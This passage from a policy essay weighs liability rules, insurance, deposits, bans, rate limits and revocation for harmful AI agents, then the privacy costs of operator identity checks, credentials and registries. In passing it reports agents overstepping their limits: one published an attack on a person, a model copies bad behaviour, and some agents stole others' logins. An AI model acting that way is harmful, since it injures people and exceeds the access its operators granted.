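If victims always recover their losses, strict liability gives the better result. If they recover only 30%, fault-based liability does better. Under fault-based liability, adding the limits then frees the operator from an expected bill of $15, which is more than the $10 the limits cost. Under strict liability, adding them only cuts the bill from $15 to $7.50, so the operator saves less than the limits cost. If victims recover 10%, neither rule gives the operator enough reason to add the limits. Verifying who operates an agent should increase the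 share that victims recover, and so make both rules work better. Judging by the fraud figures, though, that share could stay low, at least for small losses and foreign operators.

Strict liability could also be unfair. A small firm whose agent paid a false invoice might owe its supplier money as well as losing its own. Operators can't retrain a model that cheats, but its developer can, so making operators pay for everything could leave the developer with too little reason to fix it. Heavier penalties for operators who can be identified also make renting someone else's identity more attractive.

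Strict liability seems most reasonable for businesses that run many agents for profit, because they can spread the cost over their customers and recover some of it from the model's developer. For a hobbyist with one agent, a fault-based rule with a short list of required precautions would probably do more good. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have been liable for leaving the agent running for six days after the attack. The choice of rule hardly matters for intentional fraud, since the operator is liable either way and will usually try to disappear.

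Operators can also limit their personal liability by running agents through a company. If a company with $1,000 runs agents that do $1 million of damage, it can go bankrupt without paying for most of it. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill that would create a type of company owned by humans and run entirely by agents, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Hadfield and colleagues think such companies could help people sue when an agent breaks a contract, but warn that owners could use them to escape liability. Verifying who owns such a company would not help a victim recover more if the law limits the claim to the company's assets.

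### Insurance, deposits and bans

Compulsory insurance would address the problem of companies that have no assets to pay for the harm their agents cause. Because an insurer risks its own money, it has a reason to ask which model an operator uses, what limits the agents have and what went wrong before. It could charge less for a model that is less likely to copy bad behavior from other agents. But insured operators may become less careful unless they pay part of each claim. Thousands of customers may also run the same model with the same flaw, so an insurer used to separate accidents could face many claims at once and run out of money. Insurance would not affect criminals who never buy it, unless services refuse uninsured agents.

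A deposit requires less information about the operator than insurance does. The platform holds the operator's money and keeps it if the agent does harm, so it must be able to link the agent to the money, but not necessarily to a name. Suppose a fraud earns $300 and the operator has put down $500. The fraud stops being profitable if the platform catches more than 37.5% of such frauds before the operator withdraws the money, because the lost deposits then exceed the gains from the frauds that succeed. But an honest business with 50 agents would have to tie up $25,000. A platform that keeps the deposits would also have a motive to find people guilty, so somebody else should hear appeals.

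Bans are much more certain than prosecution. To ban an account, a company only has to notice the harm and connect it to the account, without proving who was typing or getting help from foreign police. With the figures from the first table and a 90% chance that the company acts, about 40% of harmful acts would lead to a ban, compared with 1.35% that would lead to a legal sanction. Criminological research finds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which favours bans. But unless other services apply the ban too, it costs the operator only the price of another identity, perhaps $30 to $60.

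Privacy-protecting agent IDs make it hard for services to share bans, but a registry could cancel all of an operator's IDs at once without telling any service who the operator is. The registry would need a quick way to correct mistakes, because an innocent business whose agent was hijacked could otherwise lose access to every service that uses the registry.

### Limits that work without a name

Some measures reduce the damage regardless of who is behind an agent or why it did the harm. The total loss from a run of harmful actions is roughly

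$$L = r \times t \times h \times (1-u)$$

where *r* is the number of harmful actions an hour, *t* the hours until somebody stops the agent, *h* the harm from each action and *u* the share that somebody can undo.

If a hijacked agent makes 20 payments of $50 each hour for 12 hours, and nobody can reverse them, the loss is $12,000. A rate limit of five payments an hour reduces it to $3,000. Also stopping the agent after two hours instead of 12 reduces it to $500, and reversing half of those payments leaves $250. A spending limit of $200 a day alone would have kept the loss to $200, though it might also have stopped the agent from paying legitimate bills.

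Limiting the number of actions does little when a single action causes most of the harm, as when an agent copies a database or publishes an attack on somebody, which people may remember even after the post is deleted. Requiring a delay or human approval before such actions is more useful. Limits on each agent also need a cap per person, because otherwise the operator can get around them by starting more agents.

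Fast revocation has a similar problem with copies, because cancelling one agent's permission doesn't stop sub-agents that keep theirs. One solution is to issue permissions that expire after a few minutes unless the operator's system renews them. When the operator or registry stops renewing them, every copy loses access, including copies nobody knew about. Agents that steal other people's logins, as the OpenAI agents did, would keep that access until the owners or the service cancelled the logins.

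| Measure | What it needs | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | The culprit's name, evidence and a willing court | Large frauds by people within reach | Rare |
| Compensation | The name of somebody with money | Careless businesses | Empty companies and foreign operators |
| Ban across services | A shared identifier | Repeat offenders | Rented names, mistaken bans |
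| Insurance | A known operator and a record | Businesses with many agents | Many claims at once |
| Deposit | Money linked to the agent | Small frauds that platforms catch quickly | Ties up honest operators' money |
| Spending or rate limit | Control over the action | Hijacked and careless agents | Single actions that do great harm |
| Delay or reversal | Control over the action | Payments and publication | Slows honest work |
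| Fast revocation | Control over permissions | Agents that start to misbehave | Stolen logins |

A registry can combine the two approaches by suspending an agent's code within seconds on good evidence of harm and leaving a court to decide whether to release the operator's name. The legal process that Hadfield and colleagues would require before anyone releases the name could take weeks, which is reasonable for deciding whom to punish but far too slow for stopping an agent that makes 20 payments an hour.

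## What identity checks cost in privacy and access

A registry that can release the name of a harmful operator also has to hold the names of all the operators who never do any harm. The seventh premise is that the benefits of verification outweigh the harm to honest people. Thieves can steal their documents, and companies or governments can link their activity across services. Some people may avoid lawful activity because someone could trace it to them, and others can't pass the check at all.

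### Stolen documents

In 2011 hackers reportedly stole the details of 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from the South Korean company SK Communications. The data included names, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, some of it encrypted, and Inside Privacy judged that the real-name law had made the breach worse. Unlike passwords, which users can change after a theft, the registration numbers were meant to last for life. Wrongdoers could also use the stolen names and numbers to pass the real-name check as somebody else.

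Companies often leave users' identity documents with contractors. The chat service Discord used 5CA, a customer-service firm, to review appeals about users' ages. An intruder seeking a ransom from Discord broke into 5CA, and about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025).

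A theft in 2026 was far larger. IDScan, a Louisiana company, checks customers' documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reported that a new dark-web shop offered scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences at the end of August. The sellers gave away Krebs's licence as a free sample. Krebs also found the licences of nine friends and relatives there, and all nine people had been travelling on or close to the date stamped on their scan. The stolen files therefore also revealed something about people's movements.

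IDScan has since told Illinois authorities that the intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 and that the theft affected 13 to 15 million people, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. The sellers counted records rather than people, and a regular customer's licence may be scanned many times. But the two figures match only if there are ten to twelve records per person, and IDScan has not seen all the stolen data. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025, so either IDScan still had it more than nine months later or the intruders got in earlier than the company believes.

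The size of a theft depends heavily on how long a company keeps documents. If a company checks 10,000 people a day and stores the images for three years, a thief will find about 11 million sets. If it deletes them after seven days, a thief will find 70,000, although one who goes unnoticed for five months can copy another 1.5 million as they arrive. A seven-day limit is realistic. Fortune (2026) reported that users' information could be stored for at most seven days in Discord's brief test of Persona, the firm that also handles Anthropic's checks.

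Deleting ID images quickly should weaken deterrence only a little, because tracing an operator requires a name, not a picture of a passport. But it makes a banned person who returns with different papers harder to recognise, because the company no longer has a face to compare.

### Why an agent's log reveals more than a browsing history

An agent's log can reveal more about its user than a browsing history, which is mostly a list of web addresses. The log also contains the requests that the agent sent to other software, with dates, budgets and anything the user wanted to avoid. For example, a request for a step-free room near a dialysis centre, with no travel on Saturdays, reveals a health condition and perhaps a religion, whereas a visit to a hotel website reveals an interest in travel.

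*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents' logs reveal about their users, using 1,000 invented people. Agents carried out four tasks for each person, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An AI model then tried to infer 17 facts about the person from the agents' requests and the replies, without seeing any conversation. It got 18% of the facts right by guessing, 26% with the log of one task and 33% with all four logs linked. Nearly all the useful information was in the content of the requests and replies. When the model saw only which tools the agents had used and in what order, it did worse than guessing.

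These gains are modest and may not carry over to real users. The model that wrote the tasks was given each person's full profile, which could have made the tasks more revealing than real ones. The attacking model could also rarely identify the person from the logs, recovering only 35 of 16,000 names, phone numbers and other identifiers.

An identity check supplies a verified name that can be linked to a log. A log that suggests its owner is diabetic does limited harm while nobody knows whose it is, but it can do a lot more once somebody attaches that name to it.

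Observers can learn a good deal about an agent's user without reading the requests. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that research questions on the web. These agents visit 70 to 140 domains per question, in a distinctive burst. Earlier research they cite found that four domains are enough to single out most people. Their attack used only the addresses and timing of the visits, which an internet provider can normally see. It recovered over 73% of the substance of users' questions, by their own measure, and up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. Running the agent on a private computer doesn't prevent this, because the traffic still passes through the provider.

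The privacy risk is greatest when one company holds both a user's name and the log of their activity, as an AI company does after checking a user's passport.

### When people hold back

On 28 April 2022 the Chinese social network Weibo suddenly began showing every user's province or foreign country beside their posts and comments. Officials had presented such labels as a defence against misinformation and foreign interference. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* uses comments that Yang and Xu (2025) were already recording every five minutes on 165 government and media accounts, which let them capture many before censors could delete them.

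Prominent comments by users in China on posts about particular provinces fell from an average of 8.21 per post to 0.42, and a smaller share of them were critical. Overseas users, the supposed targets of the policy, did not comment less, and they briefly commented more on international topics.

Yang and Xu attribute the drop in comments to hostility from other users rather than fear of the state, citing a sharp rise in insults about people's home provinces. They also reason that people afraid of punishment would be most careful when discussing their own province, but locals soon resumed commenting and outsiders mostly didn't. This is plausible, but the initial fall was about as steep for locals (from 1.85 comments per post to 0.15) as for outsiders (from 6.10 to 0.42), so fear may have played some part at first. The study covers only a few weeks, and people may have adapted later.

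The labels on Weibo were public, but most verified-operator requirements keep the operator's name private, so the Weibo result is stronger evidence against publicly labelling agents with facts about their operators than against keeping a private record. The evidence against private records is weaker because the number of people posting on the forum that Cho and Kim studied barely changed after the Korean law. But people ask agents things they would never post on a forum, such as what to do about a debt or a positive test result. They might well ask less if they had to show a passport first, though nobody seems to have measured this.

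### People who can't pass the check

About 800 million people have no official ID, according to World Bank figures in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). More than 2.8 billion, including 1.8 billion adults, have no access to a digital ID that works online.

The first figure overstates how many potential operators a document check would exclude. When the total was 850 million, over half were children whose births weren't registered, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. Many of the adults probably have no internet access either. The second figure doesn't apply to a check that uses a paper passport and a selfie, but it matters for newer privacy-protecting designs, because some would build on digital IDs and could therefore exclude more people.

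Accepting a phone number instead of an ID wouldn't solve the problem, because nearly 40% of people without an ID have had trouble getting a SIM card or phone service. Getting an ID is also difficult. Among adults without one in low-income countries, 46% said they lacked the documents needed to apply, and 44% said the office was too far away. Eichholtzer warns that digital wallets that need an expensive phone would shut out the poorest, and suggests printed QR codes instead. Even people who have a digital ID may be unfamiliar with it. In Vietnam, 70% of people have one, but fewer than 20% have ever used it.

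Other people have valid identity documents, but from a country the check doesn't accept. Foreign residents of South Korea had difficulty using many online services, and *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) describes the registration-number check as a bigger obstacle than language. Some excluded people rent someone else's identity, as programmers in Russia reportedly do to use Claude, which makes the record of names less reliable.

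### Why regulators acted against iris scans

An iris scan requires no identity documents, so in principle it could include people who lack them. But data-protection authorities in several countries have acted against World, the best-known iris-scanning scheme, usually because of how it obtained consent.

In March 2024 Spain banned World, then called Worldcoin, from collecting iris scans for three months after complaints that it had scanned minors, given people too little information and not let them withdraw their consent, according to Forkast's *Spain hits pause on Worldcoin's data collection over privacy concerns*. In October 2025 the Philippine regulator ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, to stop all processing of personal data in the country, CoinGeek reported. The regulator acted partly because the company paid people in cryptocurrency for their scans, which in its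 view made their consent invalid, according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. A month later Thailand also objected to trading cryptocurrency for scans and ordered the company to delete 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

Colombia also ordered an immediate shutdown. According to heise online's *Data protection violation*, World replied that the authorities had relied on outdated guidelines and technologies, that it stores no biometric data, and that people can decline the tokens.

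Paying people for scans also weakens deterrence, because it attracts people who want the money but have no use for the identity, and they are probably the most willing to sell it.

Davies (2024) reported in *German watchdog orders Sam Altman's biometric ID project World to delete data* that Bavaria's data-protection authority found in December 2024 that World did not meet European rules and ordered corrective measures. The authority's president said that everyone who had given World their iris data would be able to have it erased. World appealed, according to Biometric Update.

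Spain's regulator issued a warning about World's biometric scans in February 2026, before the company reopened in Barcelona, but did not ban the scans or find a violation. World had argued that the strict rules on biometric data should not apply because it checks only whether a person is unique and doesn't identify anyone. The regulator doubted this and asked why a method without biometrics would not be enough, according to PPC Land. World also says users keep their own data on their phones. The regulator replied that users don't seem to have full control, because they can reach the data only through the company's app.

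The right to erasure is hard to reconcile with a limit of one identity per person. To stop someone from enrolling twice, World has to keep enough information to recognise their iris, so it can't erase their data completely. If it did, they could enrol again as a new person, even after a website had banned them.

### Proving a credential without revealing the name

Personhood credentials, as Adler and colleagues define them, would let a service enforce the limit without learning who anyone is. Adler and colleagues leave the details open, but one common design works as follows.

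Maria wants her agent to sell things on a marketplace. Her phone creates a long random number, *s*, which never leaves the phone. The phone sends the issuer, say the tax office, a sealed version from which nobody can work out *s*. The tax office checks that Maria is a real person who has no credential yet, then adds the sealed number to a list with a million others, and it knows which entry is hers.

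When the agent signs up, Maria's phone calculates a pseudonym for that marketplace:

$$p = H(s, \text{marketplace})$$

*H* is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can work backwards from the result to *s*. The phone sends *p* to the marketplace, together with a zero-knowledge proof that *s* matches some entry on the tax office's list and that *p* comes from the same *s*.

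A zero-knowledge proof shows a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the simplest kind, the checker sends random challenges to someone who claims to know a secret. Someone who knows it can always answer correctly, while someone who doesn't will fail half of the challenges on average. The chance of guessing 40 answers in a row is less than one in a trillion. The answers reveal nothing about the secret. Newer versions put the whole proof into a single message.

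The marketplace checks the proof and looks up whether *p* already has an account. If it bans Maria and she tries again, her phone can produce only the same *p*, so the marketplace can still block her. Another shop would see a different pseudonym. Even if both shops and the tax office combined their records, they could not match the two pseudonyms to each other or to Maria, because none of them has ever had *s*.

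This protects only the credential. A delivery address or a payment card would still identify Maria, and experiments by Duan and colleagues suggest that her agent's requests would reveal facts about her under any pseudonym. The proof also doesn't show that Maria is the person holding the phone. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire or holders to verify themselves again periodically, to limit theft and resale.

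The main drawback is in handling serious offenses. If Maria's agent cheats buyers out of $10,000, the marketplace can ban *p*, but nobody can use *p* to find her name for the police.

### A code that a registry can trace

Hadfield and colleagues propose a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which keeps the separate codes but lets a registry find the person. Maria would register her agent with a third-party registry, which would record her as the agent's principal, the person legally responsible for it. The marketplace and a bank would see different codes for the agent.

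Each service then decides how much it needs to know about the agent. A weather website can ignore identity altogether. A marketplace might confirm only that the agent's ID code is valid. A bank might also check the agent's profile, which lists facts such as the AI model it uses, what it may do and who gave it permission. For a large transfer, the bank could require the agent to disclose whom it acts for.

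A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent cheated buyers, the buyers could take the marketplace's code and their evidence to court, and the escrow holder would release Maria's name, or only as much of the record as the court ordered. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing standards, without a new law or government body, but they accept that a central registry could expose sensitive information.

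| Design | What a service sees | Who can find the name | Possible sanctions | What thieves could steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport check by the service | Name and document | The service, and anyone who can compel it | Ban, lawsuit, prosecution | Documents and activity together |
| Unlinkable credential | A pseudonym | Nobody, from the credential alone | Ban from that service | The list of people enrolled, without their activity |
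| Registry with pairwise codes | A code | The registry or escrow holder | Ban, cancellation of every code, lawsuit, prosecution | The names behind the codes |

Combining the second and third designs can't provide the benefits of both. Using a credential to sue or arrest someone requires information that links it to that person. A thief can steal that information, a government can demand it, and a curious employee can use it to look up a neighbour.

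### What it takes to keep the record closed

A registry that opens a record only after a defined legal process still protects people in most everyday situations. Shops can't use the codes to combine their records on a customer, and a thief who breaks into one shop's systems gets codes instead of passports. An angry stranger can't find out who runs an agent just by asking.

All of this depends on the registry staying secure. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of having its records stolen, or about 18% over ten years. If one body held the names and another held the codes, each with the same independent risk, a thief would need both sets. Stolen records don't expire, so the two thefts could happen years apart, but the chance of both within ten years would be only about 3%.

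That calculation assumes the two risks are independent, but two bodies that share a contractor may lose their data together. China's planned split between two bodies should help against thieves, but it does not protect anyone from a government that can give orders to both.

The courts also have to examine each request properly. If a tenth of the frauds recorded in England and Wales each year led to a request for a name, judges would have to decide more than 120,000 requests, and would probably approve most of them without much thought. Some requests will also be dishonest. A company criticised by an agent could claim to be a victim just to learn who the operator is, then drop the case. The registry could reduce this risk by passing the claim to the operator, who could contest it before anyone releases the name.

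Finally, the name has to be right. If Maria rented her identity to a stranger, a flawless legal process would expose Maria.

### Checks for everyone or only for risky actions

Civil-liberties advocates doubt that such safeguards would last. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) argues that what companies call age verification always ends up as identity verification. The essay *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) calls age-check mandates "a censorship and surveillance nightmare". On this view, collecting the data predictably leads to theft or misuse, which better security only delays. A later government could also find its critics with a system built to catch fraudsters.

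The Korean law grew to cover more than four times as many websites within two years, which is some evidence that such rules spread.

Supporters of narrower checks would reply that most agents don't need to be tied to a named person. Hadfield and colleagues note that people show ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would apply stricter checks to an agent opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material. Adler and colleagues add that doing nothing also has risks, because if AI makes deception common enough, institutions may resort to systems that link people's legal identities to everything they do online.

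The economic case for narrower checks is strong if a small share of operators account for most of the serious harm. Suppose 10 million people run agents that do $100 million of harm a year. A check costs each person it covers an average of $4 in time, breach risk and lost access, and prevents a quarter of the harm it covers. Checking everyone costs $40 million and prevents $25 million of harm. If 5% of operators take the risky actions that cause 60% of the harm, checking only those operators costs $2 million and prevents $15 million. These invented figures leave out the harm that would move to actions that need no check. They also leave out self-censorship, which is hard to price. A narrow rule should cause much less of it, because people could ask an agent about a divorce, for example, without showing a passport.

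A narrow rule still needs a clear boundary. A list of actions is harder to evade than a payment threshold, since an agent can't split up opening a bank account the way it can split up a payment. But the list could grow, as the Korean law did. A legislature could guard against this by writing the list into the law, so that regulators would need a public vote to add to it.
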